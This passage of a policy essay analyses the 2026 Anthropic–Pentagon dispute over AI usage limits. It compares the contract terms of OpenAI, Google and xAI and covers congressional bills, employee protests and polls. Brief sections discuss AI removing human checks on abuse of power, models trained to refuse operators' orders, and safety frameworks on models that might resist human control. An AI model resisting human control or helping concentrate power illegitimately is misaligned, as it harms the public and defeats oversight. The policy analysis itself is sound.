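Altman went back to the Department within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed to more protections after a widespread backlash but had not yet formally signed the language. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The text adds that the Department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

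No federal statute clearly stops agencies from buying such data, so the second sentence forbids something the agencies believe the law allows. It also leaves out the word "mass", so OpenAI's wording seems to forbid tracking even one American through purchased location records without a warrant. Anthropic's carve-out would apparently let an analyst use Claude to do this.

The Department's lawyers would still have several ways to narrow the clause. Its first sentence opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so they could argue that the whole clause bans only illegal surveillance. This argument is weak because the words about purchased data would then have no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless.

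The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem. The Department's manual already limits some of its privacy rules to intentional collection. An agency that bought worldwide phone records to find foreign agents could run the Americans' records through OpenAI's model too and claim that it was intentionally tracking only foreigners. The single-city project would be much harder to defend, because the agency would have chosen to buy a month of records for an American city. An official who later looked up a particular American in the worldwide data would also be acting intentionally.

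Foreign students and other visitors remain unprotected, because the clause covers only US persons and nationals. An agency might also argue that records tied to a phone's advertising number are not "personal", but the word "identifiable" seems to cover them, since a buyer can often work out whose phone it is.

OpenAI also reported an assurance that may restrict the Department more than the adjectives do. The Department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Those agencies include the DIA but not Special Operations Command, which bought the phone-tracking tool Locate X, so the assurance does not cover every part of the Department that has bought location data. Its legal force is also hard to judge, because it does not appear in the two sentences of contract language that OpenAI quoted.

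The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week had raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. OpenAI chose which extracts of the contract to publish, and another part of the contract could qualify them. Judging by the extracts alone, though, critics who called the amended deal empty were wrong about purchased data.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced that the Department had accepted an amendment with a limit beyond the law. The timing is awkward for the Department because Michael wrote the memorandum the same day, and in it he counted Anthropic's insistence on such limits as part of the risk.

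The form of the agreement may explain the difference. OpenAI first accepted "all lawful purposes", and the amendment then presented the limit as one the Department understood and shared, so Hegseth could say that no supplier had dictated terms to him. Anthropic started from a prohibition and asked the Department to accommodate it. If so, the dispute was at least partly about who appeared to be setting the rule.

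OpenAI said it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI developer and to try to resolve things with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. The drafts that Michael and Amodei exchanged on 4 March are not public, so it is unclear whether Michael offered Anthropic this clause.

### What happens if the law changes

OpenAI's agreement is built on existing law, but the company said the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Department must keep to current standards even if it later changes them.

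The published text supports this for only one rule, Directive 3000.09, which it cites with its date, 25 January 2023. Trump ordered Hegseth in June to rewrite the directive, but OpenAI could argue that the old testing requirements still apply to its models. The separate clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. If a new policy no longer required human control in some situation, the most natural reading is that the clause would stop applying there.

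The published clauses give only the year Congress passed each surveillance law. They also refer three times to "applicable law" or "applicable laws", which lawyers normally take to mean whatever law applies when somebody acts. OpenAI may have other language that fixes the law as of a particular date, but it has not published any.

A contract fixed at February's law would also exclude later protections, such as the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie*, which strengthened protection for phone location records. The Department would still have to obey the Court, though. OpenAI presumably wants the old rules to act as a minimum, so that the contract incorporates later laws only if they are stricter. That would be sensible, but a contract would have to state it explicitly.

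A change in the law would weaken the purchased-data clause less than the others, because it names the forbidden activity instead of citing a statute. If Congress expressly allowed agencies to buy Americans' location records, the clause would probably still forbid using OpenAI's models on them. The Department's lawyers would then rely much more heavily on the opening words about applicable laws.

### Google's terms

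Google signed an agreement with the Department for classified work at the end of April. Google has confirmed the agreement, but the details come from The Information, a technology news site that cited a person familiar with the matter. The site reported that the Department may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose".

The contract does mention both subjects of Anthropic's limits. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a passage saying that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons. The passage expressly includes target selection and ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". If this were a binding ban, it might be wider than Anthropic's, because it would cover software that picks targets for someone else's weapon.

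The phrase "should not" probably isn't binding. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, thinks it carries no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. He thinks it means that such uses would be unwelcome, but that the Department would not breach the contract by going ahead. The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", which would be hard to reconcile with reading "should not" as creating a duty.

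Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, raised the separate problem that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily put a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The Department's directive uses "appropriate" with similar flexibility.

The contract's grammar also leaves its position on surveillance unclear, because the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" can apply to weapons alone or to both uses. If they apply to both, the contract does not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody oversees it properly. Google's spokesperson used almost the same phrasing in public, so the company's statements don't resolve the ambiguity.

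Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, which makes them poor protection against misuse by the government. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, publicly criticized Google's deal, writing that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

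A Google spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to the public and private sector consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The reply described Google's attitude but did not identify a contractual right Google could use if officials disagreed.

Google refused one piece of military work that year. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, after getting through an earlier stage. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A company can decline to build a product without needing monitoring or a contract clause to enforce its choice. But it cannot stop another contestant from building it, and officers on a classified network may use Gemini for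 related tasks without Google finding out.

### xAI and the companies that signed in May

Much less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It agreed to lawful use of its models, and in the last week of February it became the second developer, after Anthropic, to have its models approved by the Department for classified settings. No exceptions in xAI's contract seem to be public. If there are none, only the law and the Department's policies limit the use of its models for surveillance and weapons under that contract.

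On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its secret and top secret networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the AI start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The announcement did not include the contracts, and it was unclear which of the companies the Department had already cleared to operate on those networks.

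| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Forbids mass surveillance | Forbids lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic cannot change an installed model |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Forbids deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Forbids only what existing rules forbid | OpenAI says it keeps full control |
| Google, April 2026 | "Should not" use for mass surveillance | "Should not" use without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
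| xAI | No public limit | No public limit | Not public |

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, approved of the announcement. She thought the phrase "lawful operational use" smartly acknowledged public anxiety about the technology. The phrase reassures people who fear that the military will break the law, but not those who, like Amodei, think the law allows too much.

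The list also includes suppliers of open-weight models, which a customer can download and run on its own machines. Michael called this a new effort for the Department. The supplier of such a model cannot monitor its use or cut it off, and can normally rely only on the licence to restrict it. If the licence allows all lawful uses, the supplier sets no limits beyond those in law.

Even a firm limit is weaker when the Department has many suppliers. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that people who build AI applications on its platform choose which model to use. An analyst whose project would breach OpenAI's clause on purchased data might select a model from a company that has no such clause. OpenAI would have kept its product out of the project, but the Americans whose data was purchased would be no better off. The most permissive contract therefore largely determines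 what the Department can do with AI.

Michael gave a less contentious reason for wanting several suppliers. He told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading developer can change from month to month. That is sound purchasing advice, and following it would have reduced Anthropic's leverage even without a dispute.

### Protests by staff

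About 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and senior researchers at DeepMind. A third of the signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. Google signed its agreement with the Department within about a day of the letter.

The employees argued that Google could not enforce limits on a classified network because its own representatives would not know how the military used Gemini. In their view, the company could therefore guarantee that it had no part in serious harm only by rejecting classified work altogether. This was a stricter policy than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had sought classified work and relied on two contract terms to limit it.

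Google's management had given in to a similar protest in 2018. Around 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract expire. Fortune (2026) contrasts that decision with the leadership's refusal to give in this time.

Google risked much more by refusing the government in 2026, after the sanctions on Anthropic, than it had in 2018. The 2018 contract was worth a few million dollars, and the government did not threaten Google for leaving it. In 2026, Google had just watched the Department try to cut off its competitor Anthropic from every military contractor. Google also had a large financial interest in Anthropic, including plans to invest up to $40 billion. The public evidence does not show how much any of this influenced Pichai.

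Earlier in the year, more than 900 people at Google called on the company to support Anthropic's limits. Staff of AI companies also filed briefs for Anthropic in both court cases. Those who filed in the D.C. Circuit included employees of OpenAI and Google, rivals that were replacing Anthropic.

The effort in court may have achieved more than the letters. When Judge Lin granted the March injunction, she cited outside briefs describing harm to the public, including a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety. But the briefs could not give the employees a say in their own employers' contracts, and Google's terms came a month after her ruling.

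### How the Department replaced Claude

The Department could not switch suppliers at once. Of the leading models it used, only Claude had been on classified networks until late February, and Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System during the first weeks of the Iran war. Axios reported on 29 April that the Department was still using Anthropic's models. In early June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

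Michael gave the most precise account on 10 September, when he estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and said he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain what he was counting, so the last 10% could have been a few minor tools or some that were very hard to replace. The Department's order of 5 March had allowed 180 days for the removal, which ran out on 1 September.

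By early October the Department had said publicly that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. Sankar confirmed this on television on 11 October, saying Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

The date for Maven is less certain. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the reports from late April still connected Claude with Maven and with targeting in Iran. Both can be true if the change came in late spring or early summer. In that case, the military relied on Claude for at least the first two months of the war, after Hegseth had announced that its maker was a security risk.

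Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless. Michael was defending his own decision, and Palantir sells the ability to switch between models. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. No public comparison is available to check these claims. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed this more on the systems' restrictions, such as the lack of AI agents, than on their models.

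Replacing Claude took about seven months from Trump's order. An AI developer with a strong product therefore has some leverage over a customer that rejects its limits, but that leverage fades once competitors catch up and accept the customer's terms. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of work that the company considered dangerous but did not stop other models from being used for it.

### The civilian procurement clause

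Hegseth's January 2026 order made "any lawful use" the standard for the Department's AI contracts. Civilian agencies nearly got a similar rule. On 6 March, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, the General Services Administration published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for the government-wide contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. Officials would have had to include it in solicitations and contracts for AI.

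Under the draft, a contractor would give the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would take priority over conflicting commercial terms. The law firm Baker Botts concluded that the clause would override vendors' safety policies. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, presents the Department's ultimatum to Anthropic as background to the proposal.

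The draft would have caused particular trouble for small companies that build on another developer's model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company uses a large developer's model on standard terms it cannot negotiate, yet it would have to certify that the developer complied with every provision of GSA's clause.

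Suppose the model is Claude and the agency's police want to use the tool to track a suspect. A warrant could make that lawful, so the company would have promised to allow it. But Anthropic's general policy forbids tracking a person without their consent, so the company would also have promised to prevent it. If the police made the request, the company would have to break one of these promises. Many such companies would presumably choose a model with looser terms, and developers with stricter terms would then lose government business without any official having to confront them.

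Contractors objected quickly. GSA had allowed two weeks for comments, but on 19 March, one day before the deadline, it extended the period to 3 April and left the clause out of its next contract update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

In June GSA proposed a narrower version that focuses on protecting government data in large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the draft, which retreats from the sweeping licence and adds protections for contractors, including written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ends a contract for cause. GSA was still collecting comments in mid-June, and the draft is not binding until GSA adopts it.

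Without the licence, a civilian agency can still negotiate for every lawful use, but a developer can refuse. The retreat may have come more from contractors' worries about liability than from sympathy for usage policies, but it left the "any lawful use" requirement as mainly a military rule.

### Bills in Congress

Unlike these contracts, a statute would apply to every model the Department uses. Congress has so far preferred to create procedures. Its defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They include a committee of senior officials on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing models, neither of which forbids any particular use.

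Several Democrats tried to go further after the dispute. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to a third-party summary, Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, the bill would restrict the Department's use of AI to monitor people domestically without an individual legal basis. An agency could hardly produce one for each of 91,000 phone owners, so the bill would apparently stop the city-wide profiling that current law allows. It would also require appropriate human judgment and supervision for weapons. The bill permits temporary waivers.

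Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, comes closest to turning both of Anthropic's carve-outs into law. It would bar the Department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. It would also forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

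The defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 is the most realistic route for these proposals to become law, because Congress passes one every year. Slotkin said in June that she expected her proposals to be in the Senate committee's base text, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the committee adopted rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but not Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

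The committee also approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write Directive 3000.09 into law. It sent the bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against. Small Wars Journal describes his amendment as a way to keep humans involved in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and to override Trump's order to update the directive.

That description overstates the directive, which lets officials approve weapons that attack without a human decision each time. Writing the directive into law would be a substantial change because the Department could no longer loosen the rules by itself, but it would not enact Anthropic's ban. It would strengthen OpenAI's contract, whose weapons clause is only as strict as the rules it refers to.

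The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That would cover software that only recommends targets, which the current directive may not cover.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to give a human time to consider an AI weapon's action. A fixed time is easier to check than "appropriate" judgment. But at five seconds per target, an officer could comply with the rule and still approve a day's strikes on 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The rule would prevent the most hasty approvals, and the quality of each decision would still depend on the officer's training and conscience.

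The House has addressed surveillance less specifically. An amendment that Representative Foushee submitted in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) lists AI surveillance and profiling that raise Fourth Amendment or privacy issues among the risks of advanced AI. Listing a risk would not prohibit an agency from buying a month of phone records and analysing them.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urges Congress to include robust limits in the bill. The two chambers must agree on one text, and negotiators can drop any of these provisions. They may also add the renewal of section 702, in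 which case a bill meant to limit AI surveillance would also restore one of the government's largest sources of Americans' messages.

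## Who should set the limits

Congress has not written either of Anthropic's limits into law, so the Department and its suppliers still decide between themselves what the military may do with an AI model. The government thinks elected officials should make this choice. Anthropic thinks a supplier may refuse some lawful work. Several critics of both want Congress to decide, but they have to explain what should happen until it does.

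### The case for elected officials

Voters elect the president, who chooses the Secretary of Defense with the Senate's consent, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. After Judge Lin's ruling in August, Joel Thayer of AFPI said those "most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks what standard could determine a model's permitted uses, if not the laws of an elected Congress.

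Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells autonomous weapons to the military. Luckey worries about who would interpret a supplier's limits. Suppose a contract bans autonomous weapons except for defence, and the navy wants to use them to protect a carrier group off another country's coast. If the supplier decides whether that counts as defence, a company is making military policy.

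Anthropic's terms partly support Luckey, because "mass surveillance" has several plausible meanings. But the phrase "appropriate" human judgment in the Department's own directive is no clearer, and lawyers often disagree about what is lawful. In a lawsuit over a contract, a judge would decide what its terms meant.

Another argument concerns the military's dependence on a supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Emil Michael's account of defence leaders realizing that Claude had become indispensable and that they might lose it. A military that plans its operations around a tool has good reason to worry if the tool's maker disapproves of some of them. Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, so the danger was mainly that it would refuse to supply the next one. Any supplier can refuse or go bankrupt, and the usual protection is a second supplier,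 which the Department now has.

The argument from accountability is strongest when voters can see what officials do. Voters can judge a war, at least roughly, but they cannot judge a secret surveillance programme until somebody reveals it. Hegseth also ordered the "any lawful use" rule himself, without a vote in Congress, so appealing to Congress's authority does little to support it.

In his post of 27 February, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department obey the company's "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", as quoted in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). But the Department could obey both, because the Constitution does not require the military to profile Americans or use autonomous weapons.

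Thompson's main argument starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Thompson argues, no state will let a private company build a rival centre of power. He concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. He wrote this in the first days of the Iran war and conceded that AI models did not yet rival the military.

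This may well be right as a prediction about how states behave, but it is less convincing as a reason to remove the two limits. If AI can give a company dangerous power, it can also give that power to a president who controls it without restrictions.

### The case for the developer

Even the government's supporters accept that a company may refuse to sell. Thayer, for example, said a company may criticize the government and "decline its business", but he objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". The Department had accepted Anthropic's limits at the start. Thayer's objection would be serious if Anthropic had added them after the military came to depend on Claude.

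Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that military suppliers routinely set terms of use. A satellite company may exclude certain countries, and an aircraft maker may certify a jet only for certain conditions. Ball thinks the limit on autonomous weapons is partly like the jet's certification, because Anthropic considers its models too unreliable to power such weapons.

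Ball is less comfortable with conditions that set policy. A manufacturer can reasonably say that it has not certified a jet above some altitude, but forbidding the air force to fly there would set policy. He thinks the military should probably refuse policy limits and companies should not ask for them. Still, no law distinguishes between technical and policy limits.

A developer also knows its model's faults better than the customer does. In his January strategy, Hegseth told the Department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Rosen. (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.) Officials may be entitled to take that risk with their own forces, but a supplier that thinks it is too high has a reason not to contribute to it.

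The developer's case for setting limits is strongest on surveillance. The army and the public want much the same thing when the army buys a truck, but an agency that wants to profile Americans will be watching members of the public, whose interests may differ from its own. The law usually makes the agency ask a judge first, but agencies buy data without doing so. A carve-out for surveillance lets at least one party outside the government object.

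In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a critical essay published on Astral Codex Ten at the time of the ultimatum, Scott Alexander says no reasonable person expects Hegseth's Department to follow the law carefully. If he is right, an "all lawful uses" term offers very little protection. But contractual limits would not offer much more, since officials who ignore a statute could ignore a supplier too. Duffy observes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI can enforce its contract only by walking away. The sanctions on Anthropic showed how costly that can be.

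A company can also reverse its position. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, gives the example of OpenAI, which introduced personalized advertising in January 2026, less than two years after Altman had called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling". Anthropic went from forbidding cyber operations to allowing offensive ones over a similar period. People who rely on a company's limits therefore have little protection if its leaders or finances change.

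### Critics who shared the government's aims

Ball agreed with the Department that it should not accept a supplier's policy limits, but he strongly opposed the punishment. He thought the Department should have cancelled the contract and explained publicly why such limits were unacceptable. To deal with Claude inside other companies' products, he suggested two further steps:

- **Guidance.** The Department could advise its contractors not to accept policy limits from their own suppliers.
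- **A procurement rule.** For classified AI work, it could forbid such limits in contracts and subcontracts, and give suppliers a fixed period to waive them.

If Anthropic still refused, these rules would have kept Claude out of classified work, which was much of what the Department said it wanted. The government could have done this without calling the company a security threat or affecting its other customers. The rules would also have addressed the government's later objection about Claude in contractors' software.

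Ball described Hegseth's wider ban as attempted "corporate murder" and saw it as an attack on private property. He imagined the military asking Google for everyone's search history and threatening to designate the company if it refused. He also expected the episode to make investment in American AI riskier and foreign governments warier of buying it. The industry's growth since then does not disprove this, because it might have grown faster without the episode.

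Thompson defended the government's reasons more firmly than Ball did, but he too called the designation "an extreme measure" and wanted Anthropic to remain an American AI champion.

The four trade associations in TechNet's brief argued that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, the procurement rules protect nobody, and technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. They also feared the government was compelling a company to alter an "expressive product", which could affect their members' freedom of speech. They avoided saying whether Anthropic's limits were wise. CCIA, one of the four, wrote after the D.C. Circuit's ruling that the court had turned a defence against foreign spying into a potentially coercive procurement tool. The associations represent companies that sell to the government, so they have a financial interest in a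 supplier's freedom to set terms.

### Orders that need fewer people

Many abuses of power require the help of large numbers of people, some of whom may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Several writers fear that AI could remove this check by doing their work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, discusses how this could happen to police, spies and soldiers. A government cannot antagonize these forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. If AI takes over much of their work, the government depends on them less. It may also be able to use AI to predict unrest and stop it before protesters can pressure officials.

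That scenario may be far off, since armies still need many soldiers. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, law professor Rozenshtein (2025) discusses a nearer concern. He told Jack Goldsmith in an interview that AI of the next three to five years could "massively increase" the president's control over the executive branch. He argues that the real limit on presidents has always been "practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026). No president can personally supervise the whole civil service, but software might be able to.

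Courts can sometimes act quickly. In this dispute, a judge blocked Trump's order to all agencies within a month. But courts can act only on cases that reach them, and challenges to secret programmes seldom do.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to replace federal workers under this administration or a later one, and think the danger this poses to the rule of law has received too little attention.

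In the hypothetical city project, analysts would need 45,500 hours to profile the owners of 91,000 phones, which is a month's work for about 270 people. If each analyst had a 1% chance of reporting the project, regardless of what the others did, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 93%. If three officials ran the project with a model instead, with the same 1% chance each, it would be about 3%.

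Real analysts are not independent of each other, because they share training and loyalties, and their lawyers may have told all of them that the work is legal. Many people must have known about the NSA's collection of phone records, yet it stayed secret for years. But it took only one insider, Edward Snowden, to expose it, so it matters how many people could have done so.

One answer is to teach the model to refuse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far more capable than people, argues that such a system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason we may want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to prevent nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for people to disobey.

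Anthropic has written something similar into Claude's constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic told *TIME* magazine that it would not necessarily train its military models on the same constitution. Abiri concludes that the document does not govern those models. That goes slightly further than Anthropic's statement, because the models may still be trained on some of the same principles, but the public has no assurance that this is one of them.

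Training a model to refuse also gives more power to whoever trains it. If Claude decides which orders are illegitimate, its judgment comes from a small group of people at Anthropic. A contract limit leaves each decision with officials, which also makes it a weaker protection. The concern about concentrated power is therefore a good reason to divide control over AI rather than hand it to a single company.

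### Government misuse in safety frameworks

Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe which severe dangers they assess and what they will do about them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its main headings are recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. None mentions misuse by a government customer, though a risk report could still discuss it. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

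OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered AI abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered similar abilities and added harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. Neither list had a category for a government that uses a model against its own people. Both companies may have revised their lists since.

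These lists classify dangers by what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. That works well for biological weapons, where the ability itself is the main worry, but badly for mass surveillance, where a model needs only ordinary office skills to match addresses with names and write short profiles. OpenAI's 2025 framework also defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and an agency could profile a whole city without causing either.

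Developers therefore deal with this risk mostly through usage policies and contracts, which are the rules they relax for government customers.

### The case for legislation

Rosen argues that contracts cannot substitute for public rules on military AI. The gaps in the law are older than this administration, and OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hurriedly, in private and without congressional oversight. She also points out that the consequences reach other countries. Britain's defence ministry gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, so a decision in Washington could raise doubts about software in London, even though British voters elected neither Trump nor Amodei.

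Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that a company's terms of service should not define how the government may watch its citizens or fight wars. She criticizes Congress for doing so little. Four senior senators from both parties wrote to the two sides in February urging them to keep talking, but the letter arrived as the talks were about to end.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, that Congress should define the appropriate level of human judgment in the use of force. He added that Congress doesn't need to wait for a new law to question officials about how they used AI in Venezuela and Iran. In the same interview, Duffy doubted that Anthropic could detect surveillance if Claude ran inside most of the country's licence plate readers or data brokers. A privacy law could restrict the trade in data,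 whichever model an agency used. In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) likewise want stronger democratic institutions instead of trust in either the Pentagon or Anthropic.

Abiri would involve the public more directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. The experiment shows that the public can take part and might choose differently, but it covered a model's general behaviour, not what an intelligence agency may do with secret data.

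Thompson and Ball also think new limits should ideally come from legislation, and there is wide agreement on that. The disagreement is over what to do until Congress acts, which may take a long time. Ball writes that people who want a result soon no longer try legislation first, because passing a law could take 15 years. In the meantime, an "all lawful uses" term permits everything Congress has not yet considered, while a carve-out lets a company prohibit some of those uses.

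The carve-out seems the safer temporary rule for surveillance because Congress can override it and the Department can buy another model, but people cannot easily remove a secret file about themselves. The choice is harder for weapons because people may also die if a useful system arrives late.

Legislation would not solve everything, because government lawyers have interpreted surveillance statutes in secret before and could do so again. But unlike a supplier, Congress can require the government to keep records, give inspectors access to them, and set penalties for officials who break the rules.

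### Public opinion

Three surveys in February and March 2026 asked Americans about the dispute. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,563 adult citizens from 6 to 9 March. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

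| Survey and question | For the company | For the military | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF: may companies restrict use, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| The Economist/YouGov: may companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI any way it wants? | 44% | 25% | 32% unsure |
| Change Research: who decides if a company objects to a military use? | 42% | 17% | 23% want a compromise |
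| Change Research: do you side with Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% | 21% unsure |

More people took the company's side on every question, by margins well outside the sampling error, but only one question produced a majority. The wording probably helped Anthropic, because the Department had asked to use AI for all lawful purposes, not "any way it wants". More people might have supported the Department if the question had mentioned the law.

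Change Research states that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its figures contradict this. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. In the Morning Consult survey, 43% of Republicans thought companies should be allowed to restrict the use of their technology. Many Republicans may accept the principle but not want to side against Hegseth. But the surveys used different samples, and Trump issued his order between them.

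Opinion on the limits themselves is less divided. In the Morning Consult survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before the use of lethal force, including 81% of each party, and 70% agreed that AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. Agencies buy location records without a warrant.

On the day before Amodei's refusal, 56% of people surveyed had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When Morning Consult asked people whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, the most common choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22%. The military and AI companies were each chosen by 14%, and 25% were not sure.
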